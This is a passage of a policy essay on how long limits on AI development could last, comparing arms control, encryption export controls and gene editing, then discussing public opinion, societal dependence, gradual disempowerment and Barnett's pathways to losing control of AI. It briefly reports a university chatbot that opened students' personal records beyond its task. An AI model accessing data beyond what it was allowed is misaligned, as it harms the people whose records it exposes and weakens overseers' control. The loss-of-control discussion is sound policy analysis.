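In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so an attacker trying them all faces about 1.1 trillion possibilities at 40 bits and 65,536 times as many at 56 bits.

Faster computers made that limit hard to justify. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university workstations. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

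Strong encryption software spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached other countries over the internet in 1991, and federal investigators investigated him for three years before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because books were legal to export. Foreign firms sold strong encryption while American ones complained of lost business, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. The weak versions made for export remained in old software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make some browsers and websites use them.

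Open-weight AI models are much like the encryption software of the 1990s. People can copy both at almost no cost and use both for many lawful purposes. Training a frontier model is less similar because it still takes data centers full of scarce hardware.

Commercial pressure also weakened broader controls on military technology. Western allies used a strict committee, CoCom, to keep it from the Soviet bloc, but after the Cold War they replaced CoCom with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that export controls may take more effort to maintain as the danger recedes, because exporters push harder against them and officials care less. American controls on AI chips face similar pressure.

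### Heritable gene editing

Biologists have a tradition of restraining themselves. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. They always meant the pause to be short, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists were the keenest to end it.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants will inherit. A European convention banned the practice in 1997, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited it. Enforcement relied on ethics committees, fertility regulators and the disapproval of colleagues. A new tool, CRISPR, made editing cheap and easy after 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. A court jailed him for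 three years, and China then made the practice a crime.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's violation, and by late 2025 nobody had confirmed a case outside his project. That year, however, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research the technique. Society could withstand He's violation, which affected three children. But if one scientist published the weights of a dangerous AI model, millions of people could have it within days.

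### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough, and the last row covers only the training of frontier models.

| What governments limited | How easily outsiders can detect it | Who can do it | Is it getting cheaper? | Military value | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Fairly easily | Dozens of states | Slowly | Very high | Protection by an ally |
| US and Russian warheads | Easily for launchers, poorly for stored warheads | Two states | Little | High, but extra warheads add little | The warheads they keep |
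| Biological weapons | Poorly | Many states, some groups | Quickly | Limited | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Chemical weapons | Moderately | Many states, some groups | Slowly | Limited | Conventional weapons |
| CFCs | Easily, though slowly | A few large producers | Little | Almost none | Other chemicals |
| Strong encryption | Very poorly | Any good programmer | Very quickly | High, for intelligence | None |
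| Heritable gene editing | Poorly before a birth | Many laboratories | Quickly | None at present | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Frontier AI training | Easily at large sites | A few companies | Quickly | High and rising | None |

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, but two patterns stand out. The limit on CFCs worked best, and CFCs had a good substitute. The limit on encryption failed most completely; encryption had no good substitute and became cheaper every year. Detection is of limited help. Satellites could observe Russia's missile silos throughout, but the inspections still ended because of the war in Ukraine. A rule is easier to enforce when few actors are capable of breaking it, but a single departure can then end it.

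Frontier training resembles the nuclear cases in how few can do it and how visible it is. On cost and substitutes it resembles encryption.

### Whether great powers have given up a weapon they could not replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers limiting their work on an important weapon that had no ready substitute. They consider several apparent exceptions. British analysts thought germ weapons would have a "negligible" deterrent effect beside the hydrogen bomb. The superpowers had largely lost interest in space weapons when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that barely worked, and the United States left it in 2002, once such defences looked more promising.

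Two other cases come closer to refuting the claim. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers capped the number, size and guns of their battleships, then the most powerful weapons at sea. The treaty held until 1936, although navies put much of the effort they saved into cruisers. The United States, Russia and China stopped testing nuclear explosives in the 1990s, which made it harder to develop new warhead designs. But they already had proven designs and could study them with computer simulations. American officials now allege that China has resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

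The claim holds, but partly because it is hard to disprove. Almost every weapon has some substitute, and a historian who knows that a treaty succeeded can usually find one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also go too far when they say that great powers have not accepted invasive monitoring, since Russian officers counted warheads on American missiles for years. But neither country accepted a limit that could leave it without the weapon.

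They think the nuclear arms treaties were possible because extra warheads lost their value once each side could survive an attack and strike back. If AI reached a similar plateau, rivals might settle for rough equality, but they would have far less reason to stop if each improvement kept bringing a large advantage. Much also depends on whether governments think advanced AI would endanger its owner. Germ weapons were easier to renounce because they could infect the army that used them, and officials who fear losing control of superintelligence would see it in a similar way. But a rival may privately disagree, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed.

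### The arithmetic of endurance

If a limit has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Four of the best-known nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow (the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, START and New START) were in force for a combined total of about 91 years. Three of them ended with no replacement, a rate of about 3.3% a year. At that rate, a new treaty would have about an even chance of lasting 20 years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because three failures are too few for a reliable rate and the count leaves out proposals that never took effect, such as the Baruch Plan. A treaty can also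 remain in force while a party violates it, as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

The formula assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the risk in other years, but real risks are not. One shock can break many commitments at once. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and their withdrawals took effect within about two months of each other. Expiry dates also concentrate the risk in particular years, as New START's did.

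The longer a limit has lasted, the more likely it is to be a sturdy one. Suppose a new limit is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 2% chance of ending each year, or fragile, with a 10% chance. If it is still in place after 20 years, the probability that it is sturdy has risen from 50% to 85%. The encryption controls, however, became more likely to end over time, because every improvement in computers made them harder to defend. Limits on AI training would probably also become more likely to end over time unless regulators kept revising them.

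An AI agreement might need several limits to hold at once, for example on chips, training and research. If each limit had a 5% chance of failing each year and they failed independently, the chance that all three would last 20 years would be 5%. If the same crises ended all three at once, the chance would be 36%, the same as for a single limit.

### Autonomous weapons

In November 2026, after 13 years of talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments agreed only to start drafting rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Those rules may not be binding.

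Most governments wanted more than this. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a Peruvian diplomat had proposed in October 30 days of treaty negotiations over two years. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a mandate for those negotiations. Russia argues that existing laws of war are enough, and the United States prefers voluntary norms.

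The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other coalitions did for landmines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China did not join those treaties, and a ban without them would not cover the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale.

This limit will be hard to keep compared with the earlier cases. Many countries can build armed drones, the price is falling, and armies value them highly. Human operators could control the drones instead, but jamming can cut the radio link, which is one reason armies want autonomy. Inspectors would struggle too, because a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update.

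## Whether governments and the public will still want limits

Governments can lose the means or the will to enforce a limit. American controls on encryption failed mainly for lack of means, while the New START inspections ended for lack of will.

A government can usually regain the will to limit AI more easily than the means. A serious accident might change a president's mind in a week, but a chip registry would still take years to build. Barnett judges the political influence of AI companies reversible, a society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck". He thinks it could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the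 world.

### How dependence raises the cost of a limit

A company that starts using AI to answer its customers can go back to human staff fairly easily in the first few months. Going back is harder after several years, when the old staff have left, nobody has trained new ones, and the company has based its prices on the lower cost. Hospitals, tax offices and armed forces usually change more slowly, but they would find it harder to go back because they cannot stop work while they rebuild their staff.

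Suppose a government supports a limit only while

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the limit prevents a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do and *C* is what the limit costs. Dependence raises *C*. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use AI at work every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November. If the cost of a limit grew in proportion, it rose by half in seven months, and officials would have to think *p* half as large again to reach the same decision. The proportion is only a guess, since it counts an office worker who would miss a convenient tool the same as a nurse whose ward would have to close.

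Political support for a limit depends heavily on what it forbids. Barnett would leave existing models in use, partly to reduce political opposition. A company that answers customers with today's model would then lose little. Those who had counted on better models, such as investors in new data centres, would lose the most. A freeze on training could therefore stay politically possible for years after a shutdown of existing models had become unthinkable, provided those models were safe.

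A freeze would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Carlsmith roughly estimates when such a delay would be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay benefits the average person alive today only if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about civilisation surviving, and who estimates the risk from other threats at 0.1% a year, a cut of 0.1 points is enough. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this, though perhaps not several decades.

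Some people are much more likely to die soon than the average person. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and people with fatal illnesses have a much higher chance. If a cure seemed close, those patients and their families would be very persuasive opponents of a limit on AI development.

### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

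The chairmen examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash makes significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, a fact that became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, so spending would be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. Downloads are a better measure. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the past year, according to the chairmen's figure in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

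DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company told investigators that it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but could drop most of the others almost immediately, so it relies little on any particular model. However, it can switch quickly only because other good models are available, and switching would not help if a government restricted the whole class. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build American open models that can compete on price. Doing so would reduce the country's dependence on China but probably increase its dependence on AI.

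They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), expects companies left to themselves to ignore security in return for lower upfront costs. In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cited Chinese industry experts who warned that such scrutiny would raise costs for American companies and consumers. These experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right about the costs. If Congress adopts the ban, the number of waivers that agencies request each year would be a useful measure of their dependence on Chinese models.

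Armed forces are also coming to rely on AI. The chairmen's investigators found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required bidders to integrate DeepSeek's models, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A general who has trained units to rely on such systems will resist giving them up, and foreign inspectors would struggle to see what runs on an isolated military network.

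### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that dependence could end with people losing control of their societies for good, even if no AI system ever rebelled. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them because the systems need human work and thought.
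3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing if the employer no longer needs the strikers.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI will be better at obtaining those rewards.
5. Damage in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for lobbying, which can win it laws that make it richer.
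6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Competition is enough to drive this outcome, even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a state that holds back may fall behind its enemies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that depends on AI for revenue to one that depends on oil. Governments with large oil revenues need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say. Norway is one exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions need to be strong before the money arrives.

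The argument's weakest assumption is that people would fail to stop this while they still had votes and jobs. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that a government trying to protect human workers would itself be under pressure from companies with growing wealth and influence over public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this one-sided because the feedback in such scenarios only makes the problem worse, whereas real societies also produce protest movements, strikes and hostile governments. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

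American opinion in 2026 gives Jedlička some support, but people's behaviour fits the original argument better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. About a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People can sensibly use a technology and still want the government to restrain it, as most drivers do with cars. But dislike alone does not reduce dependence. Jedlička's backlash would have to produce laws before people lost the bargaining power that their work gives them. That possibility makes permanent disempowerment far from certain. The more modest claim, that dependence makes limits costlier and their opponents richer, needs only the first half of the argument and is much harder to dispute.

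### What the polls show

Polls have consistently found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center found in February that 63% of adults held a similar view. In the September poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. YouGov (2026) found in early June that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

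Many Americans also fear the worst outcomes. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's November comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half consider it that important to compete with China, which is the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

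None of these questions involved giving anything up. A Politico poll shows how much that can matter, though it was about data centres rather than limits on AI. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bills, a loss of nearly two-fifths of the supporters, and to 12% if it added $50. Support for a limit on AI might fall just as easily if people could see what they would lose. But they may not notice slower growth or later medicines, because neither appears on a monthly bill.

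People can also mean different things by "too fast." In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A government could satisfy many of these people by regulating electricity prices without limiting frontier training. People who want a slowdown also may not trust officials to run one, since 63% of voters in the Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a two-year delay if it cost their household $50 a month, and then asking again on the assumption that China did not slow down.

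Support for limits may vary by country. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### Elections and money

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects hearings and subpoenas.

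In August 2025, investors and executives including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that industry groups did poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' records may therefore reflect which candidates they backed in a Democratic wave more than what voters thought about AI.

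Transformer says strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But President Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. He may have some reason to compromise, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapprove of how he handles AI.

One bad election is unlikely to end the industry's influence, because so much money is at stake. Anthropic went public on November 19, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. A law that reduced that value by 1% would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion, or 175 times what Leading the Future started with. Direct lobbying costs even less. OpenAI spent only $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that was nearly seven times its 2023 total.

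Anthropic has asked for binding limits, but it is now a public company. Many of its new shareholders bought in hoping for rapid growth, and nobody knows how they will react to a long delay. Barnett adds that companies could use their own AI systems to influence public opinion, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

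In late November, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give AI this power and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

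Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Commercial rivalry may have sharpened the exchange, since Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, which had sold its first public shares six days earlier.

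All the named leaders publicly support human control, as do most voters. Deciding where to draw Amodei's line is harder. A model that recommends which claims a welfare office should refuse is completing a task. But if the office grows so busy that its staff approve every recommendation, the model is in effect deciding who gets help, although nobody chose to let it govern. Kulveit and colleagues worry about thousands of small changes like this. A better test than the label "task" might be whether officials regularly overrule the system and could still do the work without it.

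### Limits that concentrate power

People who fear losing control to AI may also fear the institutions that would prevent that loss. Carlsmith supports building the ability to restrain AI, but one of his main concerns is that restraint could give too much power to too few people.

He worries least about ordinary domestic regulation. The FAA can ground an aircraft without building or owning any, and an AI regulator could block a model without controlling it. Rival states would find it harder to keep regulation separate from control. An international body would need to see the methods behind an American model to judge whether it was safe, and American officials would expect the body's Chinese staff to pass those methods on. Governments might then prefer to put all advanced development into one joint project, or let a single dominant country impose limits on everyone else. In either case, the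 people enforcing the limits would also control the most powerful AI.

Enforcement could also threaten ordinary freedoms. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much more frightening than monitoring chips, because researchers can work almost anywhere. That is a good reason to rely on hardware controls for as long as they work. But a world without limits could also concentrate power, since one company or government might pull far ahead. If governments came to need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, citizens would have less leverage against abuses by those enforcing limits or by whoever had pulled ahead.

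Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates. Other writers would restrict what the law covers and involve the courts, but all of these safeguards, including Carlsmith's, have drawbacks.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal scope, such as Amodei's four dangers | Officials using safety powers for other purposes | The law may miss a new kind of danger |
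| Review by courts | Decisions without evidence | Delay, and judges who must rely on experts |
| Several oversight bodies | One agency or leader controlling everything | Slow decisions, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Openness | Favouritism and hidden failures | Published methods could help rivals |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent | The limit may lapse while the danger remains |

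Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. An agency could publish its decisions and reasons while keeping technical methods secret. A judge could examine classified evidence in private, as judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already do. That court usually hears only the government's side and approves most requests, so a court for AI cases should also hear from the company involved.

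Expiry dates need more care in a limit meant to last for decades. If a law lapses every five years and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that it lasts 20 years is 0.8³, or about 51%. Opponents would also know when to spend money on blocking renewal. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting only the most dangerous powers expire, such as the power to halt a company's research, while keeping chip registries and incident reports permanent. A later government that wanted to restore the limit could then use those registries and reports to do so.

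## How long the chance to impose limits will last

A chip registry helps a later government only if the registry still covers most of the chips that matter. Barnett's *The Closing Window* is the fullest argument that governments could permanently lose abilities such as tracking chips. Barnett presented the paper in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Fifteen ways to lose the ability

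Barnett lists fifteen "pathways", or developments that would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
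| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning | Training across many sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

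All five entries in the first column involve knowledge or software. A government can seize a chip or repeal a law, but it can't make people forget a training method. Three of the four reversible entries are political.

Barnett also marks which pathways can cause or worsen others. Two pathways, someone building a dangerous model and states refusing inspection, have far more links than the rest. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model, and eight cause or worsen a refusal of inspection. Some links run both ways. If a country has lost track of its chips, its rivals have less reason to trust any inspection there. If it then refuses inspectors, the missing chips become more dangerous because no outsider can estimate how many there are.

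A political failure is easy to reverse only until it causes a technical failure. If a state refuses inspectors, a new government can admit them after an election. But if the state has trained a dangerous model in the meantime, the new government inherits that model.

### Why nobody may notice in time

Barnett thinks governments can't see the point of no return coming, which makes it harder for them to decide when to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI research by itself. Officials may learn only afterwards that they have passed a threshold, so he wants them to act early. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives a similar warning in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human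 AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Barnett's paper argues from published research about each pathway, but its conclusions are judgements rather than measurements. He gives no probabilities or dates, and another expert could reasonably move several entries in the table. He also judges every pathway by whether it would defeat an internationally verified cap on training, which is a demanding plan. A government that wanted only to stop its own companies from releasing certain models could still succeed if it lost track of many chips.

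The lack of a visible threshold has an awkward consequence for his case. If no sign can show that the chance is about to end, no sign can show that it hasn't ended already. This favours measures cheap enough to be worth trying either way, and Barnett says his own would cost relatively little. He recommends five things:

- tracking existing chips, and requiring new ones to prove their location before they will work
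- keeping chip production concentrated, partly by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to countries that seem unlikely to accept inspection
- developing monitoring equipment that can withstand attack by a state
- tracking what AI systems can do, perhaps with permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- starting diplomacy with China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres

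The research and diplomacy would indeed be cheap, but part of the first recommendation would make universities and start-ups dependent on a few firms, some of which also compete with them in AI. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering them towards renting from large cloud companies.

### When binding rules become worth writing

OpenAI also says time is running out. Lehane wrote in September 2026 of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. He compared it to what OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls the "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have anything as good. Lehane fears that institutions will be too slow, while Barnett fears that even a fast and competent one may have nothing left to enforce.

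People inside the companies also want to keep the choice open. The July letter from employees of frontier AI companies said that society "may need the option to buy time", according to Deseret News (2026), which counted 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. That may be true, but the belief also gives each company a reason to keep racing until a government steps in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

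Amodei thinks binding rules are due now but would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. He describes transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs as ways to "preserve optionality" until the evidence improved.

The record partly supports him. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model beneath its R1 reasoning system. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that the Act, which leaves out defence and disruption to jobs, may be premature and may commit officials to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops.

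But waiting also had drawbacks. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, and developers had published strong models that nobody can withdraw. A chip registry set up in 2023 would not have required anyone to predict what models would do. Amodei's argument applies much more strongly to detailed rules about models than to basic records of hardware.

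### The view that slow adoption leaves time

The best-known case against hurrying is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. As a review on the legal website Jotwell explains, they divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. For example, a company invents a better language model, someone turns it into a legal research tool, and someone has to persuade law firms to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent progress in generative AI has been in invention. If diffusion is slow, society has time to adapt.

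For example, in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon surpass them. By June 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the British magazine Prospect. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the most recent version of their argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)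 call advanced AI transformative and ask for evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they have founded a research group, STABL, to study what slows it.

The critic oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the labour market may change slowly, but denies that this settles how dangerous AI is. That seems right, because slow adoption mainly delays one of Barnett's fifteen pathways, society's dependence on AI. A company can build a dangerous model, and thieves can copy it, before most hospitals or law firms have changed how they work. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, so AI research may change much sooner than radiology.

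A defender of the essay could answer that even a dangerous model needs laboratories, equipment or careless institutions before it can do great damage, and that resilience would help there. This argument is fairly strong for biological weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, which need little more than a network connection.

### Whether it is already too late

Anna August, an AI auditor, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that a pause will most likely never come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She would have governments register frontier models before deployment, set a legal deadline for reporting incidents, and send independent auditors into companies' testing environments, none of which would slow developers down.

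August's proposals come partly from a small case. A university hired her to check a chatbot meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, and she found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied either, since the chatbot was not a high-risk system and had caused no harm. August wants companies to record near misses like this one because the same behaviour could do real damage next time.

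*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, draws a similar lesson from the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The US government could stop one company, but Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. The institute wants governments to focus on the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

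August's premise is a good reason to doubt that anyone will pause alone for long, but it does not rule out a joint pause, since verification exists so that nobody has to stop first. Her three requirements would supply some of the information a joint pause needs. Axios reported in July that the AI Futures Project also accepts that people can't hold off superintelligence forever, but thinks they can delay it until the world is better prepared.

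### What could restore control

The Centre for Future Generations suggests that serious international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. An accident could reverse several of the political failures in Barnett's table. States might accept inspectors, and companies might lose influence. But an accident would not erase a published model or a training method. To help, it would have to be frightening enough to change policy and small enough to recover from, and nobody can count on that. Frightened governments also tend to write bad rules, and Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government might regulate so incompetently that it hurts the industry without protecting the public.

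AI could also help enforce limits. The Centre for Future Generations mentions automated threat detection, and LawAI, where Winter and Bullock work, has a research programme on "Automated Governance". An AI system could read far more chip logs, customs records and incident reports than human inspectors can, which might make it practical to monitor smaller clusters.

False alarms would limit the usefulness of this screening. Suppose a system screens a million small computing clusters, ten of which are doing forbidden work. If it catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, inspectors get nine real cases among about 10,000 innocent ones. They could narrow the list with a second, independent check, but they would first need legal access to the records. Offenders could also use AI to test ways of disguising their work until one succeeded.

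### Building the power to act without using it

Winter and Bullock offer a strategy for governments that don't yet know whether strict limits will be necessary. They call it radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
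3. Governments will have to oversee any technology with such military importance to some degree.
4. Building the institutions to do this well takes years.

Governments should therefore avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to write good ones quickly. Winter and Bullock want companies to report to a secure government office, more official testing of models, federal protection for whistleblowers and better security against theft. Agencies would update the definition of a frontier model, so lawmakers wouldn't have to pass a new act each time. Some rules would take effect only if a stated condition was met. Governments would also hire more experts than they currently need, and the United States might keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies.

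Much of this would hardly burden companies. Winter and Bullock say the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

Winter and Bullock, like Barnett and Scher, say they want to keep options open, but the two plans preserve different ones. Winter and Bullock think an international ban on frontier development is a bad idea, and they don't propose a chip registry or location checks. A government that followed their advice would be well informed and well staffed, but it might still be unable to find enough chips to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and they think even people who doubt the need for a halt should want one. A government that takes the possibility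 of a halt seriously needs at least some of their hardware measures as well.

### The cost if the risks prove small

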